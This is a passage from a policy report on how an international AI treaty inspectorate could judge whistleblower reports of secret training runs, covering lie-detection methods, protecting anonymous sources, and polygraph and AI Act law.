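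The choice of theory had a much larger effect on how often the models rated statements as true. They rated only 32 per cent as true when given publications on the verifiability approach, but 88 per cent when given publications on truth-default theory, which holds that people normally believe one another. (Levine developed that theory but took no part in building the tools or analysing the results.) If half of the statements were true and accuracy stayed near the average, the models given the verifiability publications would have rated about 63 per cent of the true statements as false. An engineer's chance of being believed would then depend largely on which papers the inspectorate had given its software.

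The subject of a statement can have a similar effect. In Markowitz and Levine's *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (2025), a language model classified 72 per cent of statements about friends as true, but more than three-quarters of people questioned about cheating as liars. Its best accuracy was 57.7 per cent.

*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) may offer the most relevant evidence on planted sources. It examined texts that were deceptive even though their facts were accurate. The usual verbal signs of lying were not significantly related to deception in these texts. Language models tended to classify most of them as truthful, and asking the models to reason step by step made them classify too many as deceptive. A planted source who gives accurate details about a data centre to mislead inspectors about its purpose would present much the same problem.

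### Voice stress analysis and video lie detectors

Voice stress analysis needs only a recording, so interviewers can use it on phone calls. The software looks for changes in the voice that its sellers attribute to the stress of lying. But an honest engineer who could go to prison for making the call is under stress too. The polygraph has the same basic weakness, but it measures more bodily signals. A source who disguises their voice to stay anonymous would also distort the only signal that voice stress analysis uses.

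The National Research Council concluded in 2003 that some alternatives to the polygraph were promising but that none had yet outperformed it. Brennen and Magnussen cite a later review of other physiological and neuroscientific methods, which found none with reliable and valid results. These independent reviews cover broad groups of technologies, so they do not give an error rate for any particular voice product. A seller who claims high accuracy should have to demonstrate it in an independently run test on strangers.

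Video products raise similar doubts. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* criticises a system meant to detect lies in remote job interviews from pulse and movements of the face, head and eyes. Its developers reported high accuracy, but they had tested it on only four people, whom they asked to describe pictures falsely. Such a small test is very weak evidence of how the system would perform on anyone else, especially a frightened engineer on a poor connection. Even if the law allowed such products, an inspectorate would have no good reason to use them.

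### Details that identify the source

Inspectors can corroborate an account without meeting the source, but doing so can endanger an anonymous source. The details they need to check the account, such as who was present, which document the source saw and when, can also reveal who the source is.

Account A in the verifiability example scored well because it included a badge entry, a named colleague and a phone call at 9.40. Suppose the data centre has 400 employees, of whom 60 entered Hall 2 on 4 March. Three of those 60 phoned the supplier's help desk that day, only one of them at 9.40. Anyone with the message and the operator's records could identify the author within minutes. Account B was so vague that dozens of employees could have written it, and it scored close to zero.

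A rule that rewards verifiable details penalises sources who withhold them to stay safe. The usual information protocol makes this worse. It includes a request for names, times and records, so using it on an anonymous reporting page would encourage sources to identify themselves.

The operator can use the inspectors' requests to find the author of a message without seeing the message itself. If inspectors ask for the Hall 2 badge log for 4 March, the operator knows where and when to look. Inspectors could hide their interest by requesting a year of logs from every hall, or by making the same request at several sites.

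Some sources can be identified because they have already complained at work. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, the whistleblower advocate Karl Koch recalls figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission suggesting that more than 70 per cent of the people who went to it had first raised their concerns internally. If the engineer told a manager in March that the run was illegal, and inspectors arrive in April, the manager will suspect the engineer, however carefully the engineer worded the message to the inspectors. Before they act, the inspectors should ask whether the source has told anyone else.

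### Replacing identifying details

The engineer can often give inspectors something to check without describing their own part in it. Suppose a draft of the message contains the details in the left-hand column below.

| Draft | People who could have written it | Safer version | Check without the operator's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Maria Lind and I were on the night shift when the run stopped at 2.10 on 21 March." | 1 | "Most of the chips stopped for several hours in the second half of March." | Electricity records that the inspectorate already has |
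| "I signed for the last 2,000 of the 20,000 chips." | 1 | "About 20,000 chips arrived during the winter." | Customs records from other states |
| "I saw the plan for the new cooling units, which went to five people." | 5 | "The site added cooling units on the east side of the roof before March." | Satellite images |
| "I saw the training job on a control room screen at 9.40." | 3 | "The site's job records for March should show one job running across all the halls." | None, but inspectors could look for the records during a search |

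The safer message protects the engineer because perhaps 200 employees could have written it, but it is weaker evidence that the source is an insider. Suppose 90 per cent of real insiders could report that the run stopped in the second half of March, and 15 per cent of fabricators would guess it. An insider would then be six times as likely as a fabricator to give that detail. The original message gave the exact night and hour. If 90 per cent of insiders could report those too, but only 1 per cent of fabricators could guess them, an insider would be 90 times as likely to give them.

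Some of the safer details are better evidence than others. Anyone who can buy a satellite image can describe the cooling units on the roof, so an accurate description is weak evidence that the writer works there. The interruption is much better evidence because outsiders cannot see the electricity records. In general, inspectors should look for facts that many employees know, that outsiders do not, and that the inspectorate can confirm from its own information.

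Only the last row is directly about training, and inspectors cannot check it from outside. The engineer can still help by saying which records to look for and where the operator keeps them. That information describes the site rather than the engineer.

A reporting page could give instructions such as: "Do not tell us your name, your shift or who told you. Tell us about things that many people at the site could know and that we might confirm without asking the operator." Research on the usual information protocol would not show how well this version works, because sources are asked to leave out many of the details that researchers have counted. Inspectors should use this version to get safe leads, not to test whether a source is lying.

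### Anonymous channels and proof of employment

AI insiders can already communicate anonymously, in both directions, through a service called Third Opinion. Koch's organisation, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit project based in Berlin, launched it in late 2024. Insiders contact the service through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic came from by passing it through several relays. The service helps them find independent experts and ask them questions anonymously. Insiders do not have to share confidential information or say where they work. The software is open source, and the organisation publishes reports from security tests. It can also refer people to groups that offer free legal advice, and in some cases it supplies specially secured devices.

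Third Opinion advises insiders and does not judge whether they are truthful, but it could still improve the reports that reach an inspectorate. In a survey of insiders that The Cognitive Revolution describes, about half were not confident they could tell whether something they had observed was a serious concern. The engineer who assumed that busy chips must be training a model could ask an expert what else would keep them busy, which might correct an honest mistake before it became an allegation. All the respondents doubted that regulators would understand their concerns, so an inspectorate would need staff with technical knowledge to answer its mailbox.

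An inspectorate could build a similar channel for reports. The website would give each source a random code for logging back in to read and answer questions. Replies sent with that code would come from someone with access to the same mailbox, but not necessarily the same person. Tor would hide the source's network address from the inspectorate, but an employer could still monitor a work laptop, and the message itself could reveal who wrote it.

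The inspectorate cannot tell from an anonymous mailbox whether a source works at the data centre, and Third Opinion deliberately lets people keep their employer secret. A lawyer could confirm employment. The source would show the lawyer a staff pass and payslips, and the lawyer would tell the inspectorate only that the person using a particular code had worked at the site that year. There is a partial precedent in the United States, where anyone who wants to report to the SEC anonymously and stay eligible for a reward must use a lawyer, who checks their identity. The AI inspectorate's version is only an idea, and it would need lawyers whom both the source and the inspectorate trusted and who were outside the accused state's reach.

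The wording of the confirmation affects how many people it could describe. "Worked at the site this year" might fit 400 people, while "maintained the cooling in Hall 2 in March" might fit four. The lawyer could also store the identifying details in the engineer's first draft and release them only with the engineer's permission, for example if the engineer later claimed a reward.

Confirming a source's employment, like testing their knowledge of the site, would screen out most outsiders but not planted employees. Some outsiders could pass the employment check with forged payslips.

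The neutral facility that Harack and colleagues propose could also confirm that a source belonged to a designated group without passing on a name. Nobody would stand out by travelling there, because the whole group would go. The facility could let people leave a longer account than a yes or no, but a longer account would be more likely to identify its author.

Cryptography might make the journey unnecessary. A neutral body could keep a register of staff and issue each person a digital credential that proves the holder is on the register without revealing who they are. The engineer could attach that proof to a message sent through Tor. This too is only a proposal for an AI inspectorate, and it depends on a complete register. The agreement would have to require operators to register their staff before any dispute arose, and an operator with a secret site could leave the people who work there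 off the list.

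## Which methods an inspectorate could legitimately use

An inspectorate may be able to carry out a test that it should not use. For example, giving a polygraph test to an engineer who reported a training run might be illegal where the engineer lives, or might reveal to the employer that the engineer made the report. Legitimacy also depends on how the inspectorate uses the result. A result that helps an interviewer choose the next question may be much too weak to justify searching a data centre.

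### Five tests of legitimacy

No treaty defines legitimacy for an AI inspectorate, so these five tests are a proposal:

1. Validity: the method is accurate enough for the decision that depends on it.
2. Lawfulness: the source and the interviewer can both take part without breaking the law where they are.
3. Consent: the source understands the method and can refuse it without losing anything.
4. Safety: using the method does not expose the source to the employer or the accused state.
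5. Contestability: the accused state can examine the result and argue that it is wrong.

A method should meet a higher standard of validity when a mistake would do more harm. If a weak method leads inspectors to ask an honest engineer one unnecessary question, it does little harm. If it leads them to reject the engineer, they may lose the only report of a real violation. If it leads to a search, they may use up one of a limited number of inspections.

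Read literally, the test of lawfulness would let the accused state veto contact with sources by making it a crime to talk to inspectors. The agreement therefore has to require its members to allow such contact. A source in a country that has not joined would still be breaking such a law, and inspectors should tell the source this before asking any questions.

Protecting a source conflicts with letting the accused state contest the evidence, because the state can't properly challenge an interview without seeing it, and a recording would show who the source was. Under *Article X*, the accused state also helps to approve the members of the inspection team, so it may not be safe to tell the team the source's name. The best solution is to use the source's account to find evidence that doesn't depend on the source, such as customs records, and to base the accusation on that. The state can then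 contest the records without learning who led inspectors to them.

### Laws on lie detectors

US law restricts lie detector tests much more for private employers than for the government. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Application of the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* (1991) bars most private employers from requiring, requesting or even suggesting that an employee take a lie detector test. They also may not ask about the results of a test or punish somebody for refusing one. The ban covers voice stress analysers as well as polygraphs, and it covers pretending to use a polygraph, for example by leaving one in the interrogation room to encourage confessions. The Act does not count oral or written honesty tests as lie detectors, so it does not restrict strategic use of evidence (SUE) or the verifiability approach (VA).

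The inspectorate would not be the engineer's employer, so the Act would probably not stop it from testing a volunteer in the United States. The Act would restrict a scheme in which companies sent their staff to be tested. Employers may cooperate passively with police in a criminal investigation, for instance by giving an employee time off to take a test, but they may not pay for the test or receive the results. It is unclear whether a treaty inspectorate would count as a police authority. The Act can also apply when the test takes place outside the United States. For example, it covers paperwork that a foreign company prepares in Miami for a test on the high seas.

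The Act does not apply to federal, state or local governments as employers, according to the U.S. Code's *Sec. 2006* (2024). The federal government may also test some people who work for private companies. These include employees of Defense Department contractors, if the test is part of counterintelligence work, and some contractors with access to top secret information.

In the European Union, the rules depend mainly on whether the test uses AI. An examiner who scores a polygraph chart by hand is not using an AI system, but one who relies on a neural network probably is. The EU's AI Act classifies AI polygraphs "or similar tools" as high-risk when police, border or asylum authorities use them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) lists voice stress analysis, eye tracking, brain imaging and the analysis of facial expressions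 as similar tools. High-risk systems are legal but must meet requirements such as accuracy and human oversight. A system is still high-risk if a person makes the final decision.

These requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act in July 2026, and the rules for this group of systems now start on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

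Since 2 February 2025, the EU has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons (Biometric Update, *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*). Under the Commission's draft, lie detection and emotion recognition are different purposes, but a tool that uses fear as a sign of lying may count as both. Inspectors who used such a tool on employees in a European data centre might therefore break the ban.

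The draft also covers software that helps police assess an informant's credibility by comparing statements with verified facts or with the informant's past accuracy. Such software, which is close to an automated form of SUE, is high-risk if police use it in a criminal investigation. Software that only transcribes an interview, finds duplicates or puts events on a timeline is not high-risk. If the engineer fled to Europe and applied for asylum, similar rules would cover the interview there. The Commission's examples of high-risk systems in the AI Act Service Desk's *Migration, asylum and border control management* include one that judges how plausible an applicant's story is. A tool that only highlights word-for-word differences between two statements is exempt.

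### Interviewing standards and what binds an international body

Two international documents recommend that interviewers use rapport, open-ended questions and legal safeguards instead of pressure to confess. A group of experts led by Juan Méndez, a former UN special rapporteur on torture, published the Méndez Principles on Effective Interviewing in 2021, and the United Nations published a manual on investigative interviewing for criminal investigations in 2024. Neither is a treaty, but an inspectorate could make them binding on its own staff by writing them into its rules.

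National laws might not bind the inspectorate directly either. International organisations usually have immunity from national courts, under their founding treaty or an agreement with the host country. The AI Act also exempts international organisations that use AI under agreements with the EU or its member states on law enforcement and judicial cooperation, if they adequately protect people's rights. Checking compliance with an AI treaty probably would not count as law enforcement or judicial cooperation.

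| Rules | Whom they govern | Effect on an inspectorate |
|---|---|---|
| US polygraph act | Most private employers | Probably none on testing volunteers, but companies could not make staff take part |
| EU AI Act | Companies that sell AI systems in the EU and organisations that use them there | Depends on its immunity and whether its work counts as law enforcement; its suppliers would still have to comply |
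| Méndez Principles and UN manual | Nobody, unless an organisation adopts them | Guidance |
| The AI agreement | Member states and the inspectorate | Binding |

Immunity would protect an inspector from prosecution, but not the engineer. It would also be a poor political defence, because the accused state could easily attack the result of a test that the inspectorate's own members had banned.

### How existing inspectorates question people

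The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a facility in the presence of the inspected state's representatives, who may object to questions they consider irrelevant. This lets the state contest the interview easily, but makes it very unsafe for a witness. UN Security Council Resolution 1441, adopted before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, gave inspectors far stronger powers. They could interview people in private and take them and their families out of the country for the interview.

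Neither provision mentions polygraphs. An AI inspectorate should not assume that a right to interview someone includes a right to attach sensors to them. If states wanted inspectors to have that right, they would have to write it into the agreement, and each state would then be accepting it for its own engineers too.

UN human rights inquiries have a problem closer to the inspectorate's, since governments often refuse them entry and they depend on frightened witnesses. These inquiries commonly ask whether there are reasonable grounds to believe that something happened, and they look for corroboration. They also put the witness's safety ahead of getting the testimony.

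An inspectorate's reputation could matter as much as its formal powers. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) examined 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements. International institutions carried out only 21 per cent of all the mechanisms but nine of the 13 challenge verifications. The paper takes this as a sign that institutional credibility matters in adversarial cases. Thirteen is a small number, and negotiators may have had other reasons for choosing institutions. But if the paper is right, an inspectorate has a lot to lose by relying on a test that many scientists reject.

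### Why an insider may distrust a polygraph

An engineer who has just disclosed a secret may see the polygraph as a tool governments use to catch people who do that. The US Defense Department said in March 2025 that a leak investigation could involve polygraphs (Los Angeles Times, *Pentagon is latest agency to announce leak investigation that could include polygraphs*, 2025). By October it was planning random tests for people at its headquarters (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Pentagon plans widespread random polygraphs, NDAs to stanch leaks*, 2025).

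In August 2026, investigators polygraphed about 50 members of the Joint Staff and asked whether they had given journalists unauthorised information, including about a munitions shortage (TheWrap's *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (2026)). In November, the Justice Department was threatening its top officials with lie detector tests, according to McHardy's *Trump DOJ’s Paranoid Leak Hunt Turns on Its Own Loyalists* (2026).

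Two officials told CBS News that nobody had failed the polygraph questions about leaking to the media (CBS News, *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information*, 2026). The results alone cannot show whether nobody tested had leaked anything or a leaker had passed. In *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers* (O'Neill, 2026), a former CIA officer with 27 years' service calls such tests more theatre than fact and is wary of how certain their results can seem.

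An engineer at a private American company has some protection from polygraph tests, but the employer may ask for one while investigating a specific loss, which under the Code of Federal Regulations can include the misappropriation of trade secrets. The engineer must have had access to the information, and the employer must have reasonable grounds for suspicion and explain them in writing at least 48 hours before the test. A loss that results from lawful conduct does not count, so the engineer's protection depends on whether the law clearly permits reports to the inspectorate. If the company is a defence contractor, the government might treat the report as a counterintelligence matter and give the engineer its own test.

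Legal protection for whistleblowers can also depend on their state of mind. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe that what they reported was true, although it covers only breaches of EU law. *Article X* would go further by cancelling non-disclosure agreements that conflict with the treaty and making retaliation itself a violation, but it would protect only people who act in good faith. If the engineer failed a polygraph test and the result leaked, the employer's lawyers could present it as evidence of bad faith. An honest engineer can avoid that risk by not taking the test.

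### The case for a voluntary polygraph

The case for the polygraph is strongest when an engineer who has no documents and has reached a safe country asks for a test to show that the report is sincere. An independent examiner would use the directed-lie version of the comparison question test (CQT), with narrow questions about the training run, and the inspectorate would promise never to reject a report because of the result. Defenders could then argue that the test beats unaided judgement, that the engineer has consented, that the result is only one input, and that states will trust the test because many of them use polygraphs themselves.

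The claim about accuracy is probably true of people who have not trained to beat the test. But inspectors would not have to rely on unaided judgement without it. They could ask how the engineer knows that the chips were training a model and check the answer against records. The test is also least reliable with planted sources.

Don Grubin, the psychiatrist who studied polygraph tests of sex offenders, thinks the test is well suited to informants. In CREST's *The Polygraph*, a debate hosted by a British centre for research on security threats, he gives the example of an informant who reports a bomb at Victoria Station. The examiner can ask about that one claim. His opponent, Aldert Vrij, replies that the relationship between informant and handler is too important to risk. Grubin answers that there is no evidence of harm, and that 95 per cent of the officials who manage offenders said the test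 had not damaged the relationship. But those were the officials' opinions, not the offenders', and offenders on probation cannot walk away, as the engineer can.

Free consent is difficult to obtain because the engineer badly needs the inspectorate's help and would find its request hard to refuse. The inspectorate may decide whether to investigate, pay a reward or support an asylum claim. Employers also have power over the people they test, which is presumably why American employers are not allowed even to suggest a test. When Grubin's first pilot project was voluntary, only 32 of more than 100 offenders agreed to take part.

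Refusing the test would also be only weak evidence that a source is lying. Suppose that ten of 100 sources are lying, and that 60 per cent of the liars and 30 per cent of the honest sources refuse. Of the 33 who refuse, 27 are honest. An honest source may refuse because of a lawyer's advice, a heart condition or the research on false positives. A state planting an agent would choose one who was ready to take the test, so refusing could even be slight evidence that a source was not planted.

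A rule against drawing conclusions from refusals would be hard to enforce. If the inspectorate told member states about every pass, they would soon assume that a source without a pass had failed or refused. The only reliable protection would be to report no results, but then the inspectorate could not use the test to persuade any state.

Consent also requires the engineer to understand the test, but the usual form of the CQT depends on misleading the person being tested. Vrij explains in the debate that examiners exaggerate the importance of the comparison questions, and that the British Psychological Society opposed polygraph testing because of this deception. Grubin replies that the society misunderstood the test, because the comparison questions only have to make the person think hard. For example, one study used the question of whether there was something odd about the colour blue. Grubin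 also considers the directed-lie version perfectly ethical.

That version answers much of the objection, because the examiner can tell the engineer which answers should be lies and why. But the colour-blue example doesn't support Grubin's argument much, because the examiner still had to make people think the question mattered. An honest explanation would also have to include the error rate. On the defenders' own figures, about one in five truthful people who receive a verdict fail. Hearing this might make an honest engineer more anxious about the relevant questions and so more likely to fail.

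Treating the result as only one input may not limit its influence. The first report on Mohammad Harith included his pass but left out the debriefer's doubts about him. An inspectorate could avoid this problem by forbidding anyone to reject a source because of a fail or request an inspection because of a pass. Grubin himself recommends only a closer look when a job applicant fails. But inspectors should look closely at a serious allegation anyway, so under those rules the result would make very little difference.

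The test might still be worth using because it prompts admissions. Grubin reports that offenders made about five times as many relevant disclosures in areas that used the polygraph, and says these added to what ordinary interviews had found. Vrij accepts that the test leads to more disclosures, but points out that it comes last and that any further interview would probably bring out something new. He also thinks other interview techniques are better for this purpose. An inspectorate can follow his suggestion without compromising consent or safety by giving the engineer a second careful interview.

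The case for using the polygraph is weakest on whether states would trust the results. The accused state could dispute the examiner's questions and scoring, and demand the recording, which would expose the engineer. It could also produce five loyal managers who had passed their own polygraph tests. The inspectorate could hardly dismiss those results after asking everyone to accept the engineer's. Even Grubin does not think British courts should use polygraph results as evidence.

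An inspectorate should therefore not offer or request CQT polygraph tests of its sources. It should also give no weight to a test that a source arranges privately, because the source can choose which result to send. If a test catches 80 per cent of liars and its errors are independent, a liar who takes it three times has a 49 per cent chance of passing at least once.

### Withholding evidence and asking for checkable details

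SUE also involves withholding information from the person being interviewed. In the interview about the power records, for example, the inspectors hide both the records and their interest in the interruption. A critic could say that this misleads the engineer about which question matters, much as a polygraph examiner does.

The two methods do resemble each other, but they differ in two important ways. The inspectors do not have to say anything false, and an honest engineer is not disadvantaged by not knowing which question matters, since the truthful answer is the same either way. In the probable-lie CQT, the examiner tries to get an honest person to lie and then relies on that person's reaction to the lie.

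A useful check is whether inspectors could explain the method beforehand without ruining it. The VA passes easily because its developers think it works better when people understand it. The concealed information test (CIT) does not depend on any false belief, so an examiner could explain it too, but the probable-lie CQT fails. SUE should pass if inspectors explain it in general terms, for example by saying, "We may already have information about this site, and we won't tell you all of it today. You can decline any question." This might weaken the method, because liars do worse when they underestimate what the interviewer knows, but honest consent justifies that loss.

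Inspectors may withhold evidence, but they should never invent it, exaggerate its strength or deny having any. If the engineer asks whether they have seen the power records, they can say they do not discuss their sources. They should also never hold a contradiction against an engineer who has had no chance to explain it.

With those limits, SUE does fairly well on the five tests. The small studies behind it justify further questions after a contradiction, but not rejection. An ordinary interview doesn't break any lie detector law. The accused state can contest the power records, perhaps by showing that the meter was faulty. The main danger is that a planted source could report the questions and so endanger whoever supplied the records.

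The Verifiability Approach (VA) score is too inaccurate to justify any decision about an individual source, and an accused state could reasonably object that coders disagree about how to count details. Asking the source for checkable details is easier to defend. If inspectors find a badge record that supports the source's account, for example, they can show it to the state, although a record of one person's entry would also identify the source.

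The VA's instruction has to be true as well. Inspectors who warn sources that they may check any detail should really check some.

### Permitted uses

In the table below, "guides inquiry" means that inspectors may use the method to decide what to ask or check next, but not to reject a source or request an inspection. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence, the law and the five tests, and no existing body has adopted them.

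To use the Strategic Use of Evidence (SUE) technique, inspectors need reliable private evidence and must follow the limits on withholding it. If the source is anonymous, they also need a way to reply, and should not treat a slow answer or a refusal to describe a job as suspicious. To use the Concealed Information Test (CIT), they need several details that the source denies knowing and could not have learned innocently. They also need an examiner in a safe place and a source who has already received any protection on offer and so loses nothing by refusing the test. Few cases will meet all of these conditions.

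| Method | Named source, in person | Named source, remote | Anonymous source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions about what the source saw and how they know | Guides inquiry | Guides inquiry | Guides inquiry, if the source can reply |
| Requests for checkable details | Guides inquiry | Guides inquiry | Only with conditions: no details that identify the source |
| VA score as a verdict on honesty | Unsuitable | Unsuitable | Unsuitable |
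| SUE | Only with conditions | Only with conditions | Only with conditions |
| CIT | Only with conditions | Only with conditions: the source must first reach an examiner | Unsuitable |
| CQT polygraph, including voluntary tests | Unsuitable | Unsuitable | Unsuitable |
| Voice stress analysis and video lie detectors | Unsuitable | Unsuitable | Unsuitable |
| Software that transcribes, sorts or marks details | Guides inquiry | Guides inquiry | Guides inquiry |
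| Software that judges truthfulness | Unsuitable | Unsuitable | Unsuitable |
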